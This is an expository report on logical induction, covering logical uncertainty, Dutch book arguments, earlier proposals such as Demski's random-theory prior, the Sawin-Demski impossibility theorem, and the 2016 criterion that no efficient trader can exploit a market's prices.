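# The Properties of Logical Inductors and What They Imply for Bounded Reasoning

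## Why mathematical uncertainty was a problem for probability theory

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve those probabilities by thinking for longer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a logical inductor, which gives every sentence of a formal language a probability and revises it day by day so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from the probabilities at limited risk. The paper shows that this condition implies many properties people had wanted from a good mathematical reasoner, such as confidence in theorems well before a proof is found.

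Logical induction addresses a gap in ordinary probability theory. Probability theory has good rules for uncertainty about coin tosses or the weather, but it doesn't allow for uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts, which mathematicians face every day.

### Two ways of not knowing

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) starts with the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π. Nobody has the resources to compute this digit in a reasonable time. Most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10. This seems sensible, even though the definition of π fixes the digit and nothing about it is random. Nobody has proved that all ten digits occur equally often in π, so such a theorem can't justify the answer either.

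Mathematicians make more refined guesses of the same sort. Before trying any divisions, a mathematician can reasonably assign a probability of about 1/ln N to a very large number N being prime, which is roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10¹⁰⁰. When Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, Garrabrant and his co-authors felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2), but they could not say by how much.

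Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish empirical from logical uncertainty using a computer with one input wire and one output wire, running a program that the observer knows. She might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, which she can resolve only by looking at the coin. Or she might be unsure because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and she has not done the calculation. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a claim that logic or computation already settles but that the reasoner has not yet worked out. She can resolve it by thinking alone. In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty usually occur together.

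### Theories, proofs and sentences that no proof settles

A theory, written Γ, is a set of axioms. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe addition and multiplication of the natural numbers and allow proof by induction. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule of inference, and the last sentence is a theorem. Every theory in this report is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and has axioms that a computer program can list.

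A sentence is decidable if the theory proves it or refutes it (proves its negation), and independent if the theory does neither. Every claim about a particular digit of π is decidable in PA, because the steps of calculating that digit can be written as a proof, although the proof may be far too long for anyone to produce.

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931, in the form J. Barkley Rosser later gave it, shows that every consistent theory with computably listable axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some sentence independent. Adding that sentence as an axiom produces a theory with independent sentences of its own. The second incompleteness theorem shows that such a theory cannot prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency. If the theorems of PA are true, PA does not refute "PA is consistent" either, so that sentence is independent of PA.

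### Why a coherent reasoner must know every theorem

A single law of probability is enough to cause the problem. If A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), because B is true whenever A is. Let φ be the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7, and suppose φ is true. The argument Garrabrant and colleagues make about an earlier digit then applies to φ as follows.

1. Since φ is true and decidable, PA proves it.
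2. A theorem follows from any statement whatever, so "1+1=2" implies φ.
3. By the law above, Pr(1+1=2) ≤ Pr(φ).
4. The reasoner is certain that 1+1=2, so she must be certain of φ.

If φ is false, the same steps applied to its negation show that Pr(φ) must be 0. An answer of 1/10 therefore breaks the rules of probability whether φ is true or false. A reasoner who obeys these rules must give probability 1 to every theorem, however hard it is to prove. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

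Learning does not solve the problem either. Bayesian reasoners treat probabilities as degrees of belief and update them by conditioning. When they learn E, they replace Pr(A) with Pr(A given E). If Pr(E) is already 1, conditioning on E changes nothing. A reasoner who assigns probability 1 to every provable statement from the start, as the theory requires, therefore gains nothing from calculating a digit of π. The theory does not cover reasoners who fail to meet this requirement.

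The law is based on the idea of possible worlds. In this literature, a world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence, and a consistent world is one that the theory does not rule out. Probabilities are coherent if they form a weighted mixture of consistent worlds, so that the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. Suppose that φ and ψ are each independent of the theory, and that φ implies ψ but not the reverse. There are then three kinds of consistent world: both sentences are true, only ψ is true, or neither is. If these have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, φ has probability 0.2 and ψ has probability 0.7. A theorem is true in every consistent world, so it has probability 1 whatever the weights.

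The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that three conditions guarantee coherence:

- if Γ proves φ, then Pr(φ) = 1;
- if Γ refutes φ, then Pr(φ) = 0;
- if Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then Pr(φ or ψ) = Pr(φ) + Pr(ψ).

The first two conditions explicitly require logical omniscience, so a coherent reasoner can be uncertain only about independent sentences. Yuan gives an example of what such a reasoner can still learn. Someone who accepts PA and then comes to accept that PA is consistent can drop the worlds in which "PA is consistent" is false and rescale the probabilities of the rest. But working out another digit of π doesn't eliminate any worlds, because the digit is already correct in all of them.

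A separate and stronger requirement, the "Gaifman condition", is also named after Gaifman and applies to sentences of the form "some number has property ψ". It sets the probability of such a sentence equal to the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has the property. Anyone who adds this to the three conditions for PA must be certain of every truth of arithmetic, including those that PA does not prove. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, explain that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no computer program can calculate them. The sentences with probability 1 would be exactly the true ones, so a formula defining the probabilities would yield a formula that picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula exists.

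### Dutch books

Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937) developed the standard defence of the laws of probability, which makes it harder to argue that the laws are too strict and that a sensible person should ignore them in mathematics. The defence treats degrees of belief as prices. If a share in a sentence pays 1 dollar when the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, a reasoner who gives the sentence probability 0.6 should be willing to buy or sell the share at 60 cents.

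Now suppose she prices both "it will rain tomorrow" and "it will not rain tomorrow" at 60 cents. A bookie sells her one share of each for $1.20. Exactly one share will pay out, so he owes her $1 and keeps 20 cents whether or not it rains. If her prices were 40 cents each, he would buy both shares from her for 80 cents and collect $1. A set of bets that loses money in every possible world is called a Dutch book. Prices that break the laws of probability always allow a Dutch book, and prices that obey them, called coherent prices, never do. According to the argument, a rational person's beliefs must therefore be coherent.

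Suppose the reasoner prices shares in each of the ten claims about the digit of π ("the digit is a 0", "the digit is a 1" and so on) at 10 cents. A share pays a dollar if its claim is true. The prices add up to a dollar, as they should, because exactly one of the claims is true. But a bookie who has calculated that the digit is a 7 can buy a share in that claim for 10 cents and receive a dollar. A bookie who has learned only that the digit is not a 3 can sell the reasoner a share in "the digit is a 3" and keep her 10 cents.

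Probability theory distinguishes a bookie who knows the digit of π from one who has looked at a coin before betting on it, though both may seem to be cheating. The bet on the coin is not a sure loss in the required sense, because the coin landed the other way in some possible world, whereas the bet on the digit is a sure loss because the digit is the same in every consistent world. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Ellery Eells complained in 1990 that a bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner does not in order to run a Dutch book of de Finetti's kind. The only price for a decidable sentence that is safe from every such bookie is the correct one, 0 or 1.

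### Weaker standards for limited reasoners

Statisticians and philosophers recognized the difficulty early and responded by relaxing the requirements on reasoners. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this recognition back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1950 proposed a weaker form of coherence that a limited reasoner could meet. They also credit him with requiring that the method for refining probabilities be computable. They illustrate approximate coherence with a program that, given the number 7, might output 0 or 1. A reasoner who has not run the program cannot be expected to know what it will output, but once she notices that it cannot output both, her probabilities for the two outputs should add up to at most 1.

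In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking discussed weaker versions of the Dutch book condition and suggested that the law Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) should bind a reasoner only once she has proved that A implies B. Under this relaxed law, a price of 10 cents on the digit of π is permissible until somebody does the calculation, but so is a price of 99 cents. Garrabrant and his co-authors object that Hacking's rule leaves open which probability to assign while a connection is suspected but unproven.

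Leonard Savage came closer to that question, also in 1967, when he asked for an extension of probability theory that accounts for the effort of thinking, so that a person deciding whether to calculate further could weigh that effort against the benefit. "Logical Induction" (2016) also credits him with an early form of the idea that a reasoner without better information should go by how often similar claims are true. That rule would make 10 cents the right price for a distant digit of π, assuming there is no quick way to predict such digits.

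In 1983, Daniel Garber approached the subject from the philosophy of science, in response to a problem Clark Glymour had raised in 1980. Einstein argued for general relativity in 1915 by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had established more than half a century before. Glymour pointed out that Bayesians cannot count this as support. The anomaly e was already certain, so Pr(e) = 1, and the probability of the theory given e is just the probability of the theory. Garber replied in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that Einstein's confidence rose because he made a logical discovery, that his theory implied e. An omniscient reasoner could never have made this discovery, because she would have known the implication as soon as she thought of the theory. If Garber is right, logical omniscience is a poor idealisation even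 for people who care only about empirical science.

His remedy keeps coherence and changes what counts as a possible world. He has the Bayesian work with a small language for the problem at hand, containing some hypotheses, some evidence and sentences of the form "A entails B". The language treats each of these as an unanalysed whole, like a letter in algebra, and every way of labelling the wholes true or false counts as a possible world. In some of these worlds "A entails B" is false even though A really does entail B, so a coherent reasoner may doubt it. To keep the word "entails" from being an empty label, Garber adds a condition that he calls K*:

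Pr(A and B and "A entails B") = Pr(A and "A entails B").

Under K*, the reasoner assigns probability 0 to cases where A is true and A entails B but B is false. Garber proves that some coherent assignment satisfies K* and still gives every sentence of the form "A entails B" a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except when A is a tautology and B is a contradiction.

With that freedom, conditioning on a logical fact can change a belief. The philosopher David Corfield gives a numerical example in the discussion under Yuan's article. You have derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure of it. A friend tells you that if you set the height to zero, the formula gives the right area for a flat ring. You already knew that area, but not that your formula gives it. A correct formula was certain to pass this test. If you gave a probability of 0.1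 to the formula being wrong and passing anyway, your probability that it would pass was 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Learning that it passes raises your confidence in the formula to 0.5/0.6, about 83%.

Garber's conditions do not determine the figure of 0.1, however. A reasoner can satisfy K* while giving 99% probability to an entailment that does not hold. She must also still be certain of every tautology that can be built from the unanalysed sentences, and nobody knows a method that recognises all tautologies quickly. Garber showed that doubt about entailments can be coherent, but left open how much doubt is reasonable.

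He also considered treating full coherence as a goal that a reasoner approaches as she learns more logic. He rejected this partly because the theorems of probability would then describe her beliefs only at the end of inquiry and would imply nothing very strong about them at any earlier time. This objection is relevant to logical inductors because they too become fully coherent only in the limit. The case for them therefore depends on how much can be proved about their beliefs at earlier times.

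According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Eells's *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) found flaws in both Garber's arguments and Hacking's solution. Like Hacking, Eells called for a weaker Dutch book condition, hoping that a reasoner approximately safe from bookies would also reason approximately well. Such a condition has to specify which bookies count, and the 2016 logical induction criterion counts only those whose betting strategy an efficient algorithm can produce.

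## Attempts from 2012 to 2016 and what they could not combine

Hacking, Savage and Garber relaxed the rules for limited reasoners, but none gave a method for calculating a reasoner's probabilities. Between 2012 and 2016, several researchers looked for a way to assign a probability to every sentence of a theory such as PA. Each proposal had some of the properties they wanted, but in 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computable method could have all of them.

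### Demski's random theories

In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski described a random process that builds a theory one sentence at a time. Applied to PA, it works as follows.

1. Start with the axioms of PA.
2. Draw a sentence at random, using a procedure that produces short sentences more often than long ones.
3. Discard the sentence if it contradicts those accepted so far. Otherwise accept it.
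4. Go back to step 2, and continue forever.

The probability of φ is the chance that the process ever accepts φ. Suppose φ is independent and, for simplicity, that only φ and its negation bear on it. Each draw has a 3% chance of producing φ and a 1% chance of producing its negation. The process accepts whichever comes up first and then rejects the other, so φ has probability 3/4.

These probabilities are coherent. A theorem never contradicts the accepted sentences, so the process eventually accepts it and its probability is 1. The process never accepts a refuted sentence, which therefore has probability 0. If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, a run that accepts "φ or ψ" eventually accepts exactly one of them, so the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their probabilities. The process is also non-dogmatic, meaning it gives probability 0 or 1 only to sentences that PA refutes or proves.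 Any other sentence could be drawn first, and so could its negation, so both have positive probability.

No program can carry out step 3 exactly, because no program can decide whether an arbitrary set of sentences is consistent. Demski therefore wrote a program that estimates the probability of φ by repeated sampling. In round t, the program draws sentences until it reaches φ or its negation. After each draw, it spends time t searching for a contradiction and drops the latest sentence if it finds one. The share of rounds that end in φ converges to the right probability, because undetected contradictions become rarer as t grows.

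### Why coherence in the limit is not enough

Let P_n(φ) be the probability that a program gives φ on day n, and P_∞(φ) the value to which these probabilities converge. Demski's program is coherent in the limit, meaning that P_∞ is coherent. This is a weak requirement, and Mercier and colleagues describe a much cruder procedure that meets it. The procedure goes through all sentences in a fixed order, accepts each one unless the theory and the sentences accepted so far refute it, and gives accepted sentences probability 1 and all others 0. A program can approach these values by revising its answers whenever it finds a new refutation. The probability of an independent sentence then depends on little more than its place in the list.

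Coherence in the limit also doesn't constrain a program's probabilities on any particular day. A program that is coherent in the limit remains so if we change it to give 99% to every claim of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" until it has calculated that digit. It calculates each digit eventually, so the limits of its probabilities don't change. But on every day it is almost certain of infinitely many claims, most of which are presumably false.

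Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, point out that it doesn't help much to require probability 1 on day n for every theorem with a proof of length n or less, as Demski had done. A theorem can still have any probability until n reaches the length of its shortest proof. For a claim about a long computation, that may not happen before the computation finishes.

Demski expected his own program to behave better than this. The program treats a theorem whose proof is too long to find like any other unproved sentence, so the probability it assigns to a generalisation should tend to rise as it finds true instances. He acknowledged he could not make this precise without further assumptions about the approximation.

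### Learning generalisations from their instances

Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Logicians call it a Π1 sentence because it has the form "for every x, ..." and a calculation can check any single instance. Gaifman inductivity requires that belief in a true Π1 sentence approach certainty as the reasoner sees more of its instances, up to all of them. To meet this requirement, a reasoner who keeps checking instances forever must have limiting probability P_∞(φ) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence φ.

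Demski noted that his prior lacks this property. "PA is consistent" is a Π1 sentence, since it means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. PA proves each instance, but the process may still accept "PA is inconsistent" on an early draw. It then keeps that sentence, because no collection of instances contradicts it. Demski observed that this fits the semantics of first-order logic, the logic in which PA is written. Some consistent worlds contain objects other than 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a generalisation can fail for one of those objects while holding for every ordinary number.

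Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, wanted a prior that could confirm generalisations. The Gaifman condition makes this possible. Suppose "all ravens are black" has a prior probability of 0.1. After n black ravens, its probability is

Pr(all are black | the first n are black) = 0.1 / Pr(the first n are black).

Under the Gaifman condition, the denominator falls towards 0.1 as n grows, so the probability of the generalisation rises towards 1. If the denominator fell only to 0.2, the probability would never exceed one half.

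The calculation also needs a prior above 0, because no evidence can raise a probability of 0. Full non-dogmatism is incompatible with the Gaifman condition, so Hutter and his co-authors required a positive probability only for sentences that are true in some world where the language has a name for every object. They proved that priors with both properties exist. One can build such a prior by choosing one such world for each of these sentences and mixing the chosen worlds with positive weights.

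No program can compute, or even approximate, the probabilities this construction produces. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski for this result.

### The theorem of Sawin and Demski

Sawin and Demski obtained their result at a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit that employed most of the people who developed logical induction. Their result concerns Π2 sentences, which have the form "for every x there is a y such that ...". An example is the twin prime conjecture that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), a computable method that converges to certainty about true Π1 sentences and meets some plausible coherence conditions must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 sentences.

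It follows that four properties cannot hold together:

- **Computable approximation:** a program calculates P_n(φ) for every day and sentence, and the values converge to P_∞(φ).
- **Gaifman inductivity:** P_∞(φ) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence φ.
- **Weak coherence:** if PA proves that A implies B, then P_∞(A) ≤ P_∞(B), and P_∞(A) + P_∞(not A) = 1.
- **Non-dogmatism:** no true sentence has a limiting probability of 0.

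This non-dogmatism is weaker than that of Demski's prior. The stronger kind conflicts directly with Gaifman inductivity, because an inductive reasoner must become certain that PA is consistent, even though PA does not prove it.

A sentence about its own probability shows why the four properties conflict.

1. Gödel's methods yield a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "for every k, there is a day n after day k on which P_n(S) is below 1/k". Since the probabilities converge, S is true exactly when P_∞(S) = 0.
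2. Suppose that P_∞(S) is above 0. Then S is false, so there is some number k such that P_n(S) is at least 1/k on every day after day k.
3. For that k, the claim about every later day is a true Π1 sentence, because a program can calculate P_n(S) for any given day. By Gaifman inductivity, its limiting probability is 1.
4. The claim implies "not S". By weak coherence, P_∞(not S) = 1 and P_∞(S) = 0, which contradicts the supposition in step 2.
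5. So P_∞(S) = 0, and S is therefore true. A true sentence has a limiting probability of 0, contrary to non-dogmatism.

Garrabrant and his co-authors state that computable approximation, full coherence in the limit and Gaifman inductivity are incompatible, even without non-dogmatism.

Hutter and colleagues' prior is Gaifman inductive but not computable. Logical inductors have the other three properties but lack Gaifman inductivity, so a logical inductor can become certain of every instance of a true generalisation without ever becoming certain of the generalisation itself. This is a loss for anyone who hopes to learn arithmetic from examples. But the theorem leaves little choice for anyone who wants an algorithm, and a reasoner with only the axioms of PA has no proof that rules out the worlds with extra objects.

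### Two partial successes

The theorem limits what a reasoner can believe in the end, but it does not rule out sensible probabilities before a proof arrives. In 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* announced separate solutions to two parts of the problem of assigning such probabilities: respecting logical relations between claims before proving them, and judging a claim by how often similar claims are true.

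Inductive coherence addresses the logical relations. Its definition uses sequences of sentences that are efficiently computable, meaning that a program can write down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n (at most some fixed power of n, up to a constant factor). The sentences must be easy to write down, but they may be very hard to prove. A program is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

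1. P_n(0=1) tends to 0.
2. If φ₁, φ₂, ... is an efficiently computable sequence in which each sentence provably implies the next, then P_n(φ_n) converges.
3. If φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n come from three efficiently computable sequences, and for every n the theory proves that exactly one of the three is true, then P_n(φ_n) + P_n(ψ_n) + P_n(χ_n) tends to 1. The theory need not prove which one.

If every φ_n is a theorem, then the theory proves that exactly one of φ_n, "0=1" and "0=1" is true. By the third condition, the three probabilities must therefore sum to nearly 1 for large n. The last two tend to 0, so P_n(φ_n) tends to 1. This holds even if the length of the shortest proof of φ_n grows faster than exponentially, in which case the program becomes confident long before it could find the proofs.

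A similar argument covers provably equivalent sentences φ_n and ψ_n. The condition applies both to φ_n, "not φ_n" and "0=1" and to ψ_n, "not φ_n" and "0=1". Both sums tend to 1, so the difference between P_n(φ_n) and P_n(ψ_n) tends to 0. Coherence in the limit also follows, because a sequence that repeats one sentence forever is easy to write down.

To show that such a program exists, *Inductive Coherence* modifies Demski's process to draw random computer programs instead of single sentences. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, and the process accepts the whole list if it is consistent with what it has already accepted. A single draw can therefore add an infinite pattern of sentences.

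The guarantee covers the day by which a pattern shows up in the probabilities, but not how long that day's calculations take, which may be exponential or worse. Inductive coherence also does not settle statistical guesses. For large n, the probabilities of the ten possible values of the nth digit of π must sum to nearly 1, but none of the three conditions requires each of them to be near 10%. The modified process may also handle empirical questions poorly. *A problem with the modified Demski prior* sketches an argument, with an acknowledged gap, that the process lacks the good predictive behaviour of Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable method that predicts a sequence by combining the predictions of all programs.

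*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, by Garrabrant and another group of co-authors, dealt with the statistical guesses. The test uses a sequence of powers of 3 that grows so fast that nobody can calculate the leading digits of its later members. By Benford's law, the proportion of powers of 3 that begin with a 1 is log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%. A program passes the test if its probability for "the nth number in the sequence begins with a 1" tends to log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

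Their algorithm passes, assuming no quick method can distinguish the truth values of these sentences from tosses of a coin with that bias. More generally, for any easily written sequence of sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin in this sense, the algorithm's probabilities tend to the coin's bias.

A follow-up by Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor treats the problem as one of learning from delayed feedback. A program sees the results of small computations and must predict those of large ones, with no bound on how long each result takes to arrive. A forecasting rule can therefore make many related mistakes before feedback on the first one arrives. To deal with this, their algorithm scores each rule only on widely spaced predictions that are independent of one another. When chance generates the outcomes, the algorithm's predictions converge to the best possible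 ones, although the paper's bounds on how long this takes are very weak.

Neither algorithm guarantees that probabilities will respect an implication between two claims, even when the theory proves it. MIRI reported that the methods for each part of the problem did not seem to help with the other, and that the two solutions looked hard to reconcile.

### Seventeen desiderata

Later in 2016, the logical induction paper presented an algorithm that combined the two abilities. It was unclear what would count as a full solution to logical uncertainty, so Garrabrant and his co-authors collected seventeen properties that people had proposed for a good reasoner and compared their algorithm with the list.

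| | Desideratum | What it requires | Logical inductors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computable approximability | A program calculates and refines the probabilities | Met |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | The limiting probabilities are coherent | Met |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | Probabilities roughly respect logical relations before proofs arrive | Met |
| 4 | Learning of statistical patterns | Without better information, probabilities match the rate at which similar claims are true | Met |
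| 5 | Calibration | About 30% of the claims given a probability of 30% are true | Met |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | No extreme beliefs without a proof or refutation | Met |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Any consistent theory with computably listable axioms has a positive probability as a whole | Met |
| 8 | Universal inductivity | Given enough time, the reasoner predicts at least as well as Solomonoff induction | Met |
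| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Met |
| 10 | Introspection | A reasoner who knows something also knows that she knows it | Met |
| 11 | Self-trust | The reasoner expects her later beliefs to be more accurate | Met |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice | Met |
| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Belief in a true generalisation approaches certainty as instances accumulate | Not met |
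| 14 | Efficiency | The algorithm is fast enough for practical use | Not met |
| 15 | Decision rationality | The reasoner spends her computing time on claims that matter to her decisions | Not met |
| 16 | Counterpossible questions | The reasoner gives sensible answers about what would follow from a falsehood | Unclear |
| 17 | Use of old evidence | A new theory gains support from facts already known | Unclear |

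Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet only desiderata 1 and 12, and proved that 2 to 11 follow. They take this as evidence that resistance to efficient betting strategies captures part of what good reasoning is. They also concede that how well the algorithm meets some of the twelve is debatable, since certain properties hold only in the limit and some errors shrink very slowly.

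The list is open to dispute. Introspection has several competing formal versions, including the probabilistic truth predicate that Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2013. Garrabrant and his co-authors also doubt whether a good reasoner must always know what she knows.

Desideratum 16 comes from ordinary mathematical practice. When asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, a mathematician may answer that there would be non-modular elliptic curves, which are now known not to exist. In logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so this answer is no better than any other. The coherence conditions do not explain why mathematicians prefer it.

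## The 2016 criterion: prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues make practical resistance to Dutch books an exact condition by treating the reasoner as a dealer who must buy or sell shares in any sentence at prices equal to her own probabilities. They then specify who may trade with her and how much a trader must win before her probabilities count as faulty.

### Theorems, prices and traders

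The reasoner learns mathematics from a deductive process, a computable procedure that reveals more theorems of a theory each day. D_n is the finite list of sentences the process has produced by day n, and sentences never leave the list. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example is a shared database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. The reasoner must form good opinions about theorems long before they reach the list.

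On day n she gives each sentence φ a price P_n(φ), a fraction between 0 and 1. As in the Dutch book argument, this is both her probability for φ and the number of dollars at which she will buy or sell a 1-dollar share in it. A market is a computable sequence of these daily price lists. Garrabrant and his co-authors picture a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day, which the reasoner fills in one column at a time. Each column records what she believes that day, which may differ from what she could work out. Most people know at once that "1+1 is even" is true, but with a long sum of 1s they have to count, and the spreadsheet records their opinion before they count. Some rows are about computer programs, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the example of an agent that prices the claim that its opponent in a game will cooperate.

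A trader is a betting strategy. For each day it supplies an order, which lists finitely many sentences and the number of shares to buy or sell in each. A trader may sell shares it does not own, and then owes a dollar for each one whose sentence is true. The number of shares can depend on all prices up to and including that day's, so the order contains formulas instead of fixed numbers. These formulas combine prices and fractions by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two values, and division in which the divisor is never below 1. A trader is efficiently computable, or efficient for short, if a program can write its order for day n in time polynomial in n.

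One such trader compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", using no information about what φ means. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50 cents, the gap is a tenth of a dollar, so the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ". It pays 4 cents and receives 5. The two sentences are either both true or both false, so their payouts cancel out and the trader keeps a cent.

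### Worth and exploitation

Because shares in independent sentences never pay out, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings separately in each world that the deductive process has not ruled out by day n. These are the worlds that make every sentence in D_n true and obey the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not". A trader's worth in a world is its cash (negative if it has spent more than it has received), plus 1 dollar for every share it holds in a sentence that is true there, minus 1 dollar for every such share it has sold.

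Suppose a trader buys 4 shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells 3 shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents and sells 1 share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. It pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, so its cash is −$2.47. Once "1+1=2" is on the list, the 4 shares are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the 3 it sold. Its total holdings are then worth $1.53 in worlds where Goldbach's conjecture is false and $0.53 in worlds where it is true. Before that day, they were worth −$6.47 in the remaining worlds where "1+1=2" was false and Goldbach's conjecture was true.

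A trader exploits the prices if it risks only a limited amount while its possible winnings grow without limit. Its worth is calculated on each day in every world not yet ruled out on that day.

For example, suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share a day, and the sentence joins the list on day 10.

| Day | Total paid | Worth if "1+1=2" is false | Worth if "1+1=2" is true |
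|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
| 10 | $5 | no such world remains | $5 |
| 100 | $50 | no such world remains | $50 |
| 1,000 | $500 | no such world remains | $500 |

The trader's worth never falls below −$4.50 and has no upper limit, so the trader exploits these prices. If the sentence joined the list only on day one million, the trader would have to risk just under $500,000, which is still finite.

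A trader can also exploit prices when the theory proves none of the sentences it holds shares in. Let φ and ψ be independent sentences such that PA proves "φ or ψ". A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. At first, both sentences are false in some of the remaining worlds, and the trader's worth there is −$5. Once "φ or ψ" joins the list, at least one of them is true in every remaining world. The shares are then worth at least $10, so the trader is ahead by at least $5, and by $15 where both sentences are true. Neither kind of share ever pays out, but if the prices don't change, the trader can repeat the purchase every day and gain at least $5 each time.

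Under the definition, a trader can exploit the market even if its worth grows without limit in only some of the remaining worlds. Suppose a trader buys a share of an independent sentence every day, at prices that fall so fast that it never spends more than a dollar in total. Its worth grows without limit in the worlds where the sentence is true, so it exploits the market even though it may never collect anything.

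A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices, and such a market is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues also state the criterion as an implication: if an efficient trader's worth has a lower bound, it also has an upper bound.

The criterion deals with Eells's complaint about the bookie who knows a single extra logical fact. A trader with the right digit of π written into its program can buy an underpriced share in that digit. But it exploits the reasoner only if she keeps underpricing that share forever, or if the trader has an efficient rule for finding new mistakes endlessly. She can make any finite number of mistakes, including expensive ones, and still meet the criterion.

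### Why orders must depend continuously on prices

A trader's order depends on the day's prices, so an algorithm must account for that order when it sets prices to defeat the trader. If orders can change abruptly as prices change, there may be no prices that work. For example, Gödel's methods give a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. Consider a trader that buys one share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true, and the trader has paid less than 50 cents for a share worth a dollar. Otherwise χ is false, and the trader has received at least 50 cents for a share worth nothing. The trader profits whatever price the algorithm sets.

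A continuous order cannot jump from buying to selling. The trader could buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one share at 51 cents or more, and change its order steadily in between. It would then trade nothing at 50 cents, and the reasoner can choose that price. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on precision, since a small enough change in prices barely changes what a trader does. They argue that any market with accurate beliefs about its own prices needs some condition like this.

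The condition causes little difficulty elsewhere. Garrabrant and his co-authors often sketch a proof using a trader with a sharp threshold, such as one that buys whenever a price is below 60 cents. In the full proof they replace the threshold with a narrow ramp, over which the size of the order falls gradually to zero as the price rises.

### An algorithm that meets the criterion

The main theorem of the 2016 paper is that for every deductive process, some computable market meets the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by constructing such a market from three subroutines called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

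**MarketMaker** sets prices that a single trader can't exploit. It takes the trader's order for day n, written as a formula in that day's prices, and outputs a list of prices at which the order makes almost no profit.

Suppose the order mentions k sentences. Their prices are k numbers between 0 and 1, which form a point in a k-dimensional cube. Now define an adjustment that moves the points of this cube. To each price, add the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtract the number it would sell, and cut the result off at 0 and 1. Adding shares to prices makes no economic sense, but the adjustment is continuous because the order is. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, every continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. At such a point, one of the following holds for each sentence:

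- the trader does not trade it;
- the trader buys it and the price is already 1, since otherwise the adjustment would have raised it;
- the trader sells it and the price is already 0.

A trader who buys a share for a dollar or sells one for nothing cannot profit in any world. Suppose the market has a single sentence. If the trader's order is to buy 2 × (0.7 − p) shares at price p, the fixed point is 70 cents, where the trader trades nothing. If the order is to buy one share at any price, the fixed point is a dollar.

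A program cannot always calculate a fixed point exactly, so MarketMaker tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. It can check each list because only the 2ᵏ ways of labelling the k sentences true or false matter. Continuity guarantees that some fractions close to the fixed point pass the check. Over all days, the trader's gains stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar.

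The criterion covers infinitely many traders, so the algorithm combines them into one and uses MarketMaker to set prices that this trader cannot exploit. Simply adding up the orders would not work, because one trader's unlimited losses could offset another's unlimited gains.

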